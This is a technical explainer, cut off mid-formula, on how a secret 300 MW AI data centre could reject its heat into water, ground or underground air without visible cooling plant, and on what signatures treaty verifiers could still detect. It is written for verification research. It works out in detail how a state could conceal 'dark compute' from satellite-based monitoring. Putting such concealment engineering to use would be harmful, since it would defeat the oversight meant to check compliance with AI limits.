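# Disposing of a large AI site's waste heat without visible cooling equipment: water, ground and underground air cooling compared

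## Why the heat of a large AI site matters to treaty verification

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it draws into waste heat, which it must remove to keep running. At the largest AI data centres, this heat now amounts to hundreds of megawatts (MW). Most operators release it into the air through cooling towers, chillers and fans on the roof or in the yard. Analysts use this equipment, which is visible in satellite images, to recognise AI sites and estimate their power use. A state that did without it would have to put the heat into water, into the ground, or into air drawn through underground spaces. Each option has drawbacks and leaves physical effects that an observer might measure. Those drawbacks and effects matter most to people who would have to check whether states were keeping an agreement to limit AI development.

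### What verifiers would need to find

Most proposals for such an agreement would enforce it through controls on hardware. Training an advanced AI model takes a very large number of accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic), which inspectors can count more easily than ideas or software. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules, steering newly made chips into such facilities, and finding existing chips located elsewhere. The third task is needed because a party could declare most of its data centres, pass every inspection of them, and keep one secret. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, call such undeclared capacity "dark compute" and treat detecting it as a central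 challenge for any agreement.

Sales records narrow the search for large AI sites but are not enough to find them all. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are, and the facilities that Epoch AI had located by then housed only 15% of them.

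So verifiers would also have to look for buildings. Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable for facilities above about 10 MW. They name cooling infrastructure as the key feature that separates a data centre from other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds power-grid analysis but notes that a state might generate its own electricity covertly, since some naval reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

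No binding international limit on AI computing exists as of December 2026, so verification research is preparing for an agreement that states have not yet negotiated. The nearest thing to a global AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no cap on chips or training. It is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the European Union. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree common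 safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Why electrical power becomes heat

A chip computes by moving electric charge. Each time a transistor switches, charge flows through a resistance onto or off a tiny capacitor, which turns electrical energy into heat. Memory, network switches, power supplies, pumps and fans also end up turning the power they draw into heat. An aluminium smelter stores part of its electricity as chemical energy in the metal it ships, whereas a data centre sends out only data, carried by light with a power of milliwatts in an optical fibre.

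Conservation of energy then fixes how much heat must leave:

*rate of change of heat stored in the site = electrical power in − heat out*

If the site runs steadily and its temperature stays constant, the left side is zero, so heat out equals power in. An imagined AI site that rejects 300 MW continuously (the example site) therefore draws 300 MW and disposes of about 2.6 terawatt-hours of heat a year.

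Storing the heat is not a lasting way round this. If the cooling stopped and the example site's halls held a million cubic metres of air, that air would warm by about 15 °C every minute, assuming it absorbed all the heat. The racks and concrete would slow the warming, but not for long enough to matter to a training run of several weeks. Water stores far more heat than the same volume of air, but the site would still need about 620,000 cubic metres of fresh cold water each day (about 250 Olympic swimming pools) to absorb its heat with a 10 °C rise.

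Converting the heat back into electricity does not help much either. With cooling water at 45 °C and surroundings at 15 °C, a perfect engine could turn about 9% of the heat into work, and a real engine would recover less. Any of that electricity used on the site would become heat again.

Generating power on site adds to the waste heat. The example site's 300 MW covers only the data centre. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a reactor supplying the site would have to reject roughly another 600 MW.

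### What ordinary cooling plant looks like from above

In a modern AI data centre, a liquid usually carries the heat to the edge of the building, where one of three kinds of machine transfers it to the air. These machines and their fans are the visible cooling plant.

A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating some of the water that runs through it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes towers as rectangular or square clusters with large circular fan openings, each several feet across. Towers can also show whether a site is running. Satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia showed condensed water vapour above some towers, and coloured smears where fans were turning when the picture was taken. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used both to judge which buildings were in operation.

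A chiller is a refrigeration machine that uses electricity to move heat from a cooler liquid to a warmer sink. Air-cooled chillers stand outdoors and look like boxes or shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. The Federation of American Scientists finds that these fans are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel, whereas 50 centimetres is enough for most other features of a large data centre. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, hidden from satellites, but they transfer the heat to another water circuit, which in an ordinary plant carries it to a cooling tower.

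A dry cooler blows air over finned tubes that carry warm liquid, without evaporating water. From above, a large installation looks like an array of fans. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, about a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, describes several such arrays beside the buildings.

Mistaking dry cooling equipment for evaporative towers can make an estimate far too high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that applying its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to dry, air-cooled condensers, and a dry fan removes much less heat than an evaporative one of the same size.

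### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. It looks for three features in combination: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories may share the size and shape of a data hall, but they seldom have all three. Once the analysts have a site, they identify the type of cooling, count the units, and count or measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the capacity of each unit. The rest is arithmetic:

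*IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total site power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI uses the peak PUE because a site has to cope with the hottest days, and Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off, which puts cooling capacity somewhere between IT power and total power.

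One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the method at its best. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter, from which the model estimates a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion (3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton, and 4,396 watts per ton), that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

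Omaha is not typical. Epoch AI could compare its model's predictions with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and both matched almost perfectly. Elsewhere it checked the model against other reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. It expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI also tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at an unfamiliar site could well be larger than the 77–118% range suggests. Still, a verifier whose estimate is within a factor of 1.4 can easily tell a 300 MW site from a 30 MW one.

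A more serious limitation is that Epoch AI mostly studies sites that nobody is hiding. It learns of them from company announcements, news reports, other databases and permits, then examines the images. Even so, it estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The method also doesn't suit every known site. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators, so a roof without fans is weak evidence that a building holds no AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as the power used by each rack increases.

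### The 300 MW example site

How many accelerators could the example site run? The best public figures come from SpaceX's share prospectus, which Epoch AI cites for Colossus 2: 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors with 220 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, which makes 2.0 kilowatts (kW) for each accelerator. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, on Epoch AI's standard assumption, and brings the figure to 2.28 kW. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts total site power at around 1.3 times IT power, so each accelerator accounts for nearly 3 kW of waste heat:

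*300 MW ÷ 2.96 kW ≈ 101,000 accelerators*

The site could run about 110,000 accelerators at a PUE of 1.2, or about 94,000 at 1.4, so a round 100,000 GB300-class accelerators is a fair working figure. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation needs more power per chip. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives roughly 190 to 230 kW or more for a rack of 72. With the same overheads, the site could run roughly 63,000 to 77,000 of these chips.

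By Epoch AI's conversion, those 100,000 accelerators would have the computing power of about 250,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. That is 2.5 times the size of the cluster Teague and colleagues chose as their test of a frontier-scale training run. Yet the example site would have only about a quarter of the IT power of Colossus 2, which stood at 946 MW in August 2026. Its chips would make up about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Far more chips than that have owners nobody has identified with confidence, so an inventory of chips alone could not rule out such a site.

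Ordinary cooling equipment would make the example site conspicuous. It would need about 20 cooling-tower fans of the size used at Omaha, or 130 to 180 air-cooled chillers. The chiller estimate is based on Colossus 2, where Epoch AI counted 121 chillers and estimated that they provide about 200 MW of cooling. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had independently counted 119 and reached the same capacity in its report *xAI's Colossus 2*.

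A state could hide all of this, but the site would still give off 300 MW of heat. Underwater data centres, for example, need no chillers or cooling towers, as Teague and colleagues explain, yet a cluster drawing 150 to 200 MW would continuously warm the surrounding sea. Hiding the cooling changes the heat sink, meaning the body of water, ground or air that finally receives the waste heat. It therefore also changes the signature, which is any measurable effect from which an observer could infer that the site exists or is running. Thermal satellites are only one way of looking for such effects, and researchers disagree about how well a hidden site could evade every method.

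Three families of heat sink could take the place of visible cooling plant:

- **Rivers, lakes and the sea.** The site draws in water, warms it in a heat exchanger and returns it.
- **The ground.** Wells pass the heat to groundwater, or buried pipes pass it to soil and rock.
- **Air, by way of underground equipment.** Fans and heat exchangers sit in tunnels or caverns, and the warmed air still has to leave through openings at the surface.

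## From chip to heat sink: temperatures, rack density and energy losses

Heat takes much the same route through the building whether the hidden heat sink is water, the ground or underground air. The temperatures along that route determine how warm the sink can be, how much water or air it must supply, and whether the site also needs refrigeration.

### The path of the heat

The transistors produce heat, which spreads through the silicon into a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip with liquid running through fine channels inside it. In NVIDIA's newest machines, the liquid is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Pipes carry the warmed liquid from the rack's cold plates to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, heat passes through thin metal walls into a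 second circuit, the facility loop, and the cooled liquid returns to the rack. The facility loop normally ends at outdoor cooling equipment. At a site without such equipment, it would end at another heat exchanger, which would transfer the heat to river water, well water or tunnel air.

Engineers keep these circuits apart because dirt would soon block the channels in a cold plate. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's specification, sets a water quality standard even for the facility loop, so raw river water or seawater would need its own exchanger. Each exchanger leaves the coolant a few degrees warmer than the water that cools it.

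### How much water or air a rack needs

One formula governs every stage of the route:

*heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise*

Heat is the power the fluid must carry away, in kilowatts. Mass flow is the kilograms of fluid passing each second. Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of the fluid by 1 °C, about 4.18 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air. Temperature rise is how much the fluid warms between inlet and outlet.

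Take a rack that gives off 130 kW. Supermicro, another server maker, lists 125 to 135 kW for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA accelerators that came out before the GB300. If water may warm by 10 °C, the rack needs:

*130 ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kilograms, or 3.1 litres, per second*

A pipe less than 5 centimetres across can carry that at a moderate speed. Air may warm by more, say 15 °C, but a cubic metre of it weighs only about 1.2 kilograms:

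*130 ÷ (1.0 × 15 × 1.2) ≈ 7.2 cubic metres per second*

The air would take up more than 2,000 times the volume of the water. A standard rack is 0.6 metres wide and about 2.3 metres high, so air would have to cross its front at more than 5 metres per second even if the whole area were open, and the electronics block nearly all of it. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow through the same openings. A 130 kW rack needs about 12 times as much air as an 11 kW one, so pushing that air through the same openings would take well over a thousand times the fan power.

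Most data centres don't face this problem. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical rack at respondents' sites averaged just over 11 kW, and that 76% of sites had no rack of 30 kW or more. AI racks are much denser because their accelerators have to exchange data very quickly. In NVIDIA's design, 72 accelerators work as a single unit, joined by copper links that have to be short.

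### Power and coolant limits of the newest racks

The example site is assumed to use GB300 racks, for which Lenovo lists a thermal design power of 135 kW and peaks of up to 155 kW. Thermal design power is a figure for planning cooling and wiring, and actual consumption varies with the workload. According to another Lenovo page, liquid carries away 118 kW of the heat and air carries away 18 kW, because fans still cool the storage drives and some of the network and power components. The air-cooled part alone is more heat than a typical rack in the Uptime survey produces in total.

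The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, removes the fans. Four cloud companies were already running its racks in July 2026 (Mitchell, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) cites three power levels from NVIDIA's October datasheet: 227 kW at the highest setting, 187 kW at the setting with the best performance per watt, and 156 kW when software distributes power across the site. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kW, and GIGABYTE allows for up to 240 kW.

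NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a guide for companies building large AI sites, gives a much higher figure of 330 kW for a Vera Rubin cabinet. That equals the capacity of three of the four 110 kW power shelves in GIGABYTE's rack, so it may be the electrical supply capacity with one shelf in reserve. For heat, 227 kW looks like the better upper figure.

These settings change how many chips a given amount of waste heat represents. With site-wide power sharing, NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 MW, or 120,000 into 300 MW. At 230 kW per rack, 300 MW may power as few as 63,000. An inspector who knew the site's exact heat output and the chip model could still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of nearly two.

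NVIDIA specifies that coolant can enter the rack at up to 45 °C at every power level. The liquid leaves at about 55 °C, and the company reports no loss of performance. The design flow is at least 1.5 litres per minute per kilowatt. At that minimum, the heat-flow formula gives a rise of about 10 °C, which matches the stated temperatures.

Coolant this warm is at the upper end of ordinary practice. ASHRAE, the American society that sets cooling guidelines for data centres, classifies liquid-cooled systems by the warmest facility water they accept, from W17 (17 °C) to W45 and an open-ended W+. Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* notes that few systems can run consistently above 45 °C. However, IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60 °C liquid 16 years before NVIDIA's design, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia’s latest trick for cooling its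 data center hardware is hot water*.

Lenovo requires a higher flow rate for the GB300 rack when the coolant is warmer. The last column below is calculated from the heat-flow formula, using 118 kW of heat in the liquid.

| Coolant entering the rack | Flow required (litres per minute) | Pressure drop (psi) | Coolant leaving the rack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 | 2.3 | about 55 °C |
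| 30 °C | 71 | 3.2 | about 55 °C |
| 35 °C | 89 | 4.9 | about 55 °C |
| 40 °C | 119 | 8.5 | about 55 °C |
| 45 °C | 177 | 18.4 | about 55 °C |

The flow rises just enough to keep the outgoing liquid at about 55 °C, which suggests that the designers meant to hold that temperature. Tripling the flow multiplies the pressure drop by eight, so pumping coolant through the rack takes 24 times the power. That is still less than 0.4 kW, about 0.3% of what the rack draws. Going a few degrees higher would be harder, because coolant entering at 50 °C could warm by only 5 °C, and the rack would need about 350 litres a minute at nearly four times the pressure drop.

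### From the heat sink back to the rack

The coolant can never be as cold as the heat sink, because heat crosses an exchanger only if one side is warmer than the other. The gap an exchanger needs is called its approach temperature. A smaller gap requires a larger exchanger, because halving the average temperature difference between the two fluids roughly doubles the surface needed to transfer the same heat. GIGABYTE rates its 1,800 kW CDU at an approach of 4 °C. One unit can serve nearly eight Vera Rubin racks at full power, and the example site would need about 170 units.

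The lowest liquid temperature a sink can deliver to the racks is the sink's own temperature plus the approach temperatures of the heat exchangers in between. The sums below use GIGABYTE's 4 °C for the CDU and assumed values of 3 °C with water and 5 °C with air for the exchanger at the sink. An approach of 5 °C is good for a dry cooler.

| | Water at 15 °C | Air at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Approach at the sink | 3 °C | 5 °C |
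| Facility water reaching the CDU | 18 °C | 40 °C |
| Approach at the CDU | 4 °C | 4 °C |
| Coolant entering the rack | 22 °C | 44 °C |
| Margin below the 45 °C limit | 23 °C | 1 °C |

With the water sink, the site does not need a chiller. The river could warm to 38 °C before the coolant exceeded the limit. With the air sink, the racks only just stay within that limit. Dust on the fins, a hotter afternoon, or warm exhaust drifting back into the intake would eliminate the last degree of margin. A cheaper dry cooler with a 10 °C approach would deliver coolant at 49 °C.

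Hot weather also limits how much the cooling air can warm. If coolant leaves the rack at 55 °C, the facility loop returns to the sink at about 51 °C, and the air must leave the dry cooler below that temperature. Air that enters at 35 °C can therefore warm by at most 16 °C, and by less in a cooler of reasonable size. By the heat-flow formula, a smaller temperature rise means that more air is needed to remove the same heat. River water could in principle warm by 20 °C or more, but environmental rules and the need to protect river life usually set a much lower limit.

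Older hardware that needed coolant at 25 °C, rather than at up to 45 °C, could still use the 15 °C water, with 3 °C to spare, but it could use outside air only below about 16 °C. In many countries its chillers would therefore run for most of the year.

The air-cooled parts have a stricter limit. Lenovo's GB300 rack accepts room air at up to 35 °C, and no heat exchanger can keep the room that cool using outside air that is already at 35 °C. If 13% of the example site's heat leaves the racks in air, about 40 MW needs a cooler sink or a chiller. Vera Rubin racks would reduce this load but not eliminate it, because a site still has other equipment to cool with air. NVIDIA's reference design keeps a separate, cooler water circuit for this purpose.

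### Chillers and the energy they add

If the sink is too warm, a chiller can make up the difference. Engineers measure its efficiency by the coefficient of performance (COP), which is the heat that the chiller removes divided by the electricity it uses. That electricity turns into heat as well, so the sink receives both:

*heat to the sink = heat removed × (1 + 1 ÷ COP)*

At a COP of 5, removing 300 MW of computing heat takes 60 MW of compressor power, and the sink must absorb 360 MW. If total power is capped at 300 MW, as at the example site, the compressors use 50 MW, leaving 250 MW for everything else.

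The COP depends mostly on how far the chiller must raise the heat's temperature. The COP of a perfect machine equals the cold temperature divided by the temperature difference, both in kelvin. Lifting heat from 20 °C to 50 °C gives an ideal COP of about 10, and a real chiller might reach half of that. Lifting it from 41 °C to 55 °C gives an ideal COP of more than 22. NVIDIA quotes an industry estimate that each degree added to a chiller plant's temperature cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4%.

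A site whose dry coolers can't quite reach the required water temperature on hot days can use chillers for just the remaining few degrees, which engineers call trim cooling. Suppose the air outside reaches 40 °C. The dry coolers bring the facility water down from 51 °C to 45 °C, and chillers take it the last 4 °C to the 41 °C that the CDUs need. The chillers handle 40% of the heat, or 120 MW, so at a COP of 5 their compressors would draw 24 MW. NVIDIA expects a site in a place like Ireland to need trim cooling only in the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona might need it for much of the year, with full mechanical cooling at the peak.

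With 45 °C coolant, chillers might run for about 1% of the year in some climates, says Ali Heydari, director of data centre cooling at NVIDIA, which sells the racks. Yet NVIDIA's own reference campus has chillers in both of its utility buildings, as well as dry coolers outside. A short running time doesn't mean a builder can leave chillers out, because a site that needs them for only four days a year still has to buy them and supply them with power. Its sink must also take the extra heat on those days.

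PUE, the ratio of total power to IT power, captures part of this energy use: chilling all the computing heat at a COP of 5 adds 0.2 to PUE. The average in Uptime Institute's surveys fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 as operators cut the waste that was easiest to remove, then only to 1.52 by 2026. Donnellan and colleagues find that new sites routinely reach 1.3 or lower. Giving larger sites more weight lowers the 2026 average to 1.36, according to Uptime's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). This weighted average is more relevant to a site of hundreds of megawatts.

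PUE counts fans inside a server as IT equipment but pumps and chillers outside it as overhead, so replacing server fans with liquid cooling can save electricity and still raise the PUE. An annual average PUE also does not show the peak heat load. Chillers that run for 1% of the year add only 0.002 to the average, but while they run at full load the site's sink has to take a fifth more heat.

A verifier can estimate a site's IT power by dividing its measured heat by its PUE. Even if the verifier measured the example site's 300 MW exactly, the IT power would be 273 MW at a PUE of 1.1 but only 197 MW at the survey average of 1.52. Knowing the type of cooling would narrow that range.

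The energy penalty is unlikely to deter a determined state. Compressors drawing 60 MW all year would use about 0.53 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $32 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The site's 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. Finding another 60 MW of supply and a sink that can take 20% more heat could be harder than paying for the electricity.

### Does a hidden heat sink limit rack density?

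The heat balance gives a verifier no reason to expect that a site with an unusual heat sink must use sparse, low-power racks and so be either large or weak. The CDU separates the racks from the sink, and the sink receives the combined heat from all the racks. At a PUE of 1.3, the example site has about 230 MW of IT power, enough to run roughly 1,000 racks of 227 kW, 1,700 of 135 kW, or 21,000 of 11 kW. The river would receive 300 MW in every case.

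Rack density depends on the cold plates, the flow through the pipes, the temperature of the arriving coolant and the electrical supply, not on the size of the sink. The sink limits the site's total heat. If it can take only 100 MW, the site can run only a third of the example's computing power, however the operator arranges the racks.

If the sink delivers coolant above 45 °C, the site has to run each rack at lower power or add chillers. A 15 °C water sink is far below that limit, but summer air is close to it, and so would be any sink that warmed up as the site used it. Blowing air directly through the racks, with no liquid circuit, would also limit a site to low rack densities, wherever the air finally went.

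Rack density has a limited effect on the size of the building. NVIDIA's 250 MW-class example has 1,536 accelerator racks in a building of about 90,000 square metres. If each rack had the dimensions of Lenovo's GB300 rack, the racks would cover roughly 1% of that floor. Aisles, pumps, power equipment, networking and offices take up the rest. Spreading the racks out can also reduce computing performance, since NVIDIA's design limits the links of its main network to 500 metres. A state building underground would have good reason to prefer dense racks because it has to dig out every cubic metre, so high density is not evidence against a hidden site.

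### When the coolant runs too warm

A chip is hotter than its coolant by an amount proportional to the chip's power. If the coolant warms by 5 °C and nothing else changes, the chip warms by at least 5 °C. Hotter transistors leak more current, which adds a little more heat. Lenovo says water cooling has the benefit of keeping processors cooler, so they use less power and can run faster.

When a chip reaches its temperature limit, its control circuits throttle it, lowering its clock speed and voltage so that it produces less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip shuts down.

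Suppose that a Rubin accelerator using 1,800 watts, the figure in one of NVIDIA's performance projections, reaches a limit of 85 °C at full power with coolant at 45 °C. Across that 40 °C gap, each extra degree in the coolant reduces the power the chip can use by 45 watts, or 2.5% of full power. With coolant at 50 °C, the chip would have to drop to 1,575 watts, a cut of 12.5%. The loss of speed could be as small as 4%, because power varies roughly with clock speed times the square of the voltage, and voltage falls along with clock speed. Parts of the chip that do not slow down, such as memory, would make the loss of speed larger.

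NVIDIA's lower power setting for a Vera Rubin rack cuts its power from 227 to 187 kW, or by 18%. Because this setting gives more performance per watt, performance must fall by less than that. A site whose heat sink ran warm in August could choose the lower setting and continue its training run. The setting applies to every chip, which matters because the accelerators in most large training runs work in step and wait for the slowest, so a few racks at the warm end of a pipe could otherwise hold back thousands of others.

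A sudden loss of the heat sink is more serious than a warm summer. NVIDIA's reference design gives the accelerators' cooling plant no battery backup, so in a power cut it relies on the water in the loop to absorb heat until the generators start. If a Vera Rubin rack kept running at full power and its share of the loop was 1,000 litres, that water would warm by about 3 °C a minute. It would take around seven minutes to reach 45 °C from 22 °C, but only about 20 seconds from 44 °C.

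## Discharging heat into rivers, lakes and the sea

Water at 15 °C can cool the newest AI racks without a chiller. Power stations have used rivers and seas for cooling for more than a century, and several data centres now do too. The evidence a verifier could find afterwards depends more on the volume and speed of the water that receives the heat than on the site's equipment.

### How once-through cooling works

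Taking in water, warming it and returning it is called once-through cooling. Google's data centre at Hamina, on the south coast of Finland, cools its two oldest buildings this way. Vuorela (2023), in *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi*, an environmental assessment for Google's Finnish subsidiary, describes most of the steps:

1. Seawater enters two intake pipes, each 1.6 metres across, which reach about 130 metres out from the shore.
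2. Screens catch what would block the machinery. In a typical plant, fixed bars stop driftwood and ice, and finer moving screens stop weed and fish.
3. Pumps in the basement of an old power plant push the water along a pipe bridge to the data halls.
4. In the heat exchangers, a closed loop of water from the server rooms gives up its heat to the seawater.
5. The warmed seawater flows back to the sea through an outfall.

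Only the pipes, the pumping station and the outfall need to be near the water. None of them looks like a cooling tower or a field of fans, although building them requires digging up the shoreline.

### Flow and pumping power for the example site

The heat-flow formula gives the amount of water. If the example site warms its water by 10 °C, it needs:

*300,000 kW ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 7,200 kilograms, or 7.2 cubic metres, per second*

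Hamina has a second pair of intake pipes, each 2 metres across. A pair that size could carry the example site's flow at just over 1 metre per second. The intake screens need a much larger open area than the pipes, so that water passes through slowly enough for fish to swim away. American rules favour a speed of no more than about 0.15 metres per second, at which the example site would need 48 square metres of open screen.

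The power for pumping depends on the head, which is the height the water must climb plus an allowance for friction in the pipes and exchangers. With a head of 30 metres and pumps that are 80% efficient:

*1,000 × 9.81 × 7.2 × 30 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.65 million watts, or 2.65 MW*

That is less than 1% of the site's power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it would cost about $1.4 million a year, compared with $32 million for running chillers on the full heat load.

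A 30-metre head is a cautious assumption for a site on the coast. A deep intake adds little to the head, because water in a submerged pipe rises to sea level unaided. At Rennesøy, near Stavanger, Norway, fjord water flows by gravity from a depth of 100 metres into a basin at the data centre, according to Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy*. The Lefdal Mine data centre, further up the coast, lies below sea level, so it needs no high-capacity pumps to lift water to the heat exchangers, according to its supplier ABB. A head of 10 metres would cut the example site's pumping power to about 0.9 MW.

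This is a modest discharge by power industry standards. A nuclear reactor generating 1,000 MW of electricity releases about 2,000 MW of heat, nearly seven times as much as the example site, and would need 48 cubic metres of water per second for the same 10 °C rise. Gravelines, on the French coast near Dunkirk, has six reactors of about 900 MW each. At full output it releases nearly 11,000 MW of heat into the sea, about 36 times as much as the example site. Many coasts could therefore physically absorb 300 MW.

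### Data centres that already use seawater

Lefdal comes closest to the example site. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) describes a former olivine mine with data halls 700 metres inside a mountain and very little visible outside. It was using 80 MW of capacity in late 2025, and twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each cool the level that holds this capacity. The operator offers liquid cooling for racks of up to 300 kW. Two further phases would bring the total to 400 MW. A state could therefore use existing engineering to run dense AI racks underground on fjord water, although nobody has yet done it at 300 MW.

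Green Mountain's site at Rennesøy is smaller and occupies six halls in a former NATO ammunition store. It has no outdoor chillers, but its backup power is still visible. According to the company's pollution permit application, *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), the site has ten diesel generators outside, each with its own chimney, and the company tests them for an hour a month.

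The same permit case gives a small lesson in what secrecy can achieve. Norway's regulator asked for the capacity, flow and temperature difference of the cooling system. Follaug (2025), in *Svar på forvaltningsmelding*, the company's reply, puts the difference at 10 °C, but in the public copy the capacity and flow are blank. Anyone can estimate them from the heat balance. The company's website advertises 25 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.18, which makes 29.5 MW of heat at full load and a flow of about 0.7 cubic metres per second. (Computer Weekly gives temperatures of 8 °C going in and 20 °C coming out, which would mean a slightly smaller flow.)

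A site beside the sea may still have cooling towers, as Google's Hamina data centre does. iTnews' *Google's sea-water cooled Nordic data centre* reported Google's early statement that its cooling relied entirely on seawater, using a tunnel that a paper mill had built in the 1950s. Only the first two buildings use once-through cooling. The next four have cooling towers supplied with seawater, and Google was considering either more towers or air cooling for the four planned after 2023. Its permit allows it to take 80 million cubic metres of seawater a year and put 2,200 terajoules of heat into the sea, an average of 2.5 cubic metres per second and 70 MW. Towers release most of their heat to the air, and Vuorela expected the expansion to fit within the existing permit.

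Some of Hamina's heat also goes to the town. Google (2026) says its heat recovery scheme is designed to cover 80% of the local district heating network's annual demand. A verifier who measured only the discharge to the sea would miss that heat and so underestimate the computing, especially in winter, when the town needs the most heat.

HiCloud, a company based in Shenzhen, China, opened a commercial undersea data centre off Hainan in 2023, according to University of Georgia's *China Opens World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*. Its newer project lies 10 kilometres off Lingang, in Shanghai. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) gives it a planned capacity of 24 MW, but offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts World's First Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) puts the first phase at only 2.3 MW. The example site would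 need more than 100 modules of that size. Construction of the second phase had not started in June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The Lingang project is also visible, because its power equipment sits on a 32-metre-high steel platform above the submerged cabin.

Efficiency figures for these sites include targets and guarantees as well as measurements, so they need careful reading. Hamina's figure comes from the continuous measurements that Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports for each campus. Lingang's is a design value, according to City News Service's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. The water temperature for Lefdal comes from the operator's slides, published by Datacenter Forum.

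| Site | Capacity | Water supply | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamina | 70 MW of heat to the sea (average allowed by permit) | Gulf of Finland | 1.10, measured |
| Lefdal Mine | 80 MW in use | Fjord, 9 °C | 1.15, guaranteed |
| Rennesøy | 25 MW of IT power | Fjord, 8 °C | 1.18, operator's average |
| Lingang | 2.3 MW built, 24 MW planned | East China Sea | 1.15 or less, design |

None of these PUEs is below Google's average of 1.09 across all its large data centres, most of which are inland. China Daily reports that seawater cooling at Lingang cuts electricity use by 22.8%. If that refers to total electricity and the site meets its design PUE, the conventional site used for comparison has a PUE of about 1.49, close to the world average in Uptime Institute's survey. Seawater cooling saves energy compared with an average data centre, but a well-run site on land does as well without it, so a low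 PUE is not evidence of hidden cooling by a river, lake or the sea.

### Warming a river

Suppose the example site stands on a river that carries 200 cubic metres per second. Once its heat has spread evenly through all that water, the river is warmer by:

*300,000 kW ÷ (200,000 kg/s × 4.18) ≈ 0.36 °C*

The discharge is 10 °C warmer than the river and makes up 1/28 of the total flow, so mixing warms the river by the same 0.36 °C.

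Full mixing takes a long way. Turbulence mixes the water from top to bottom within a few hundred metres, because rivers are shallow, but it works across the width far more slowly. A standard estimate for a discharge at the bank is:

*mixing distance ≈ 0.4 × speed × width² ÷ sideways mixing rate*

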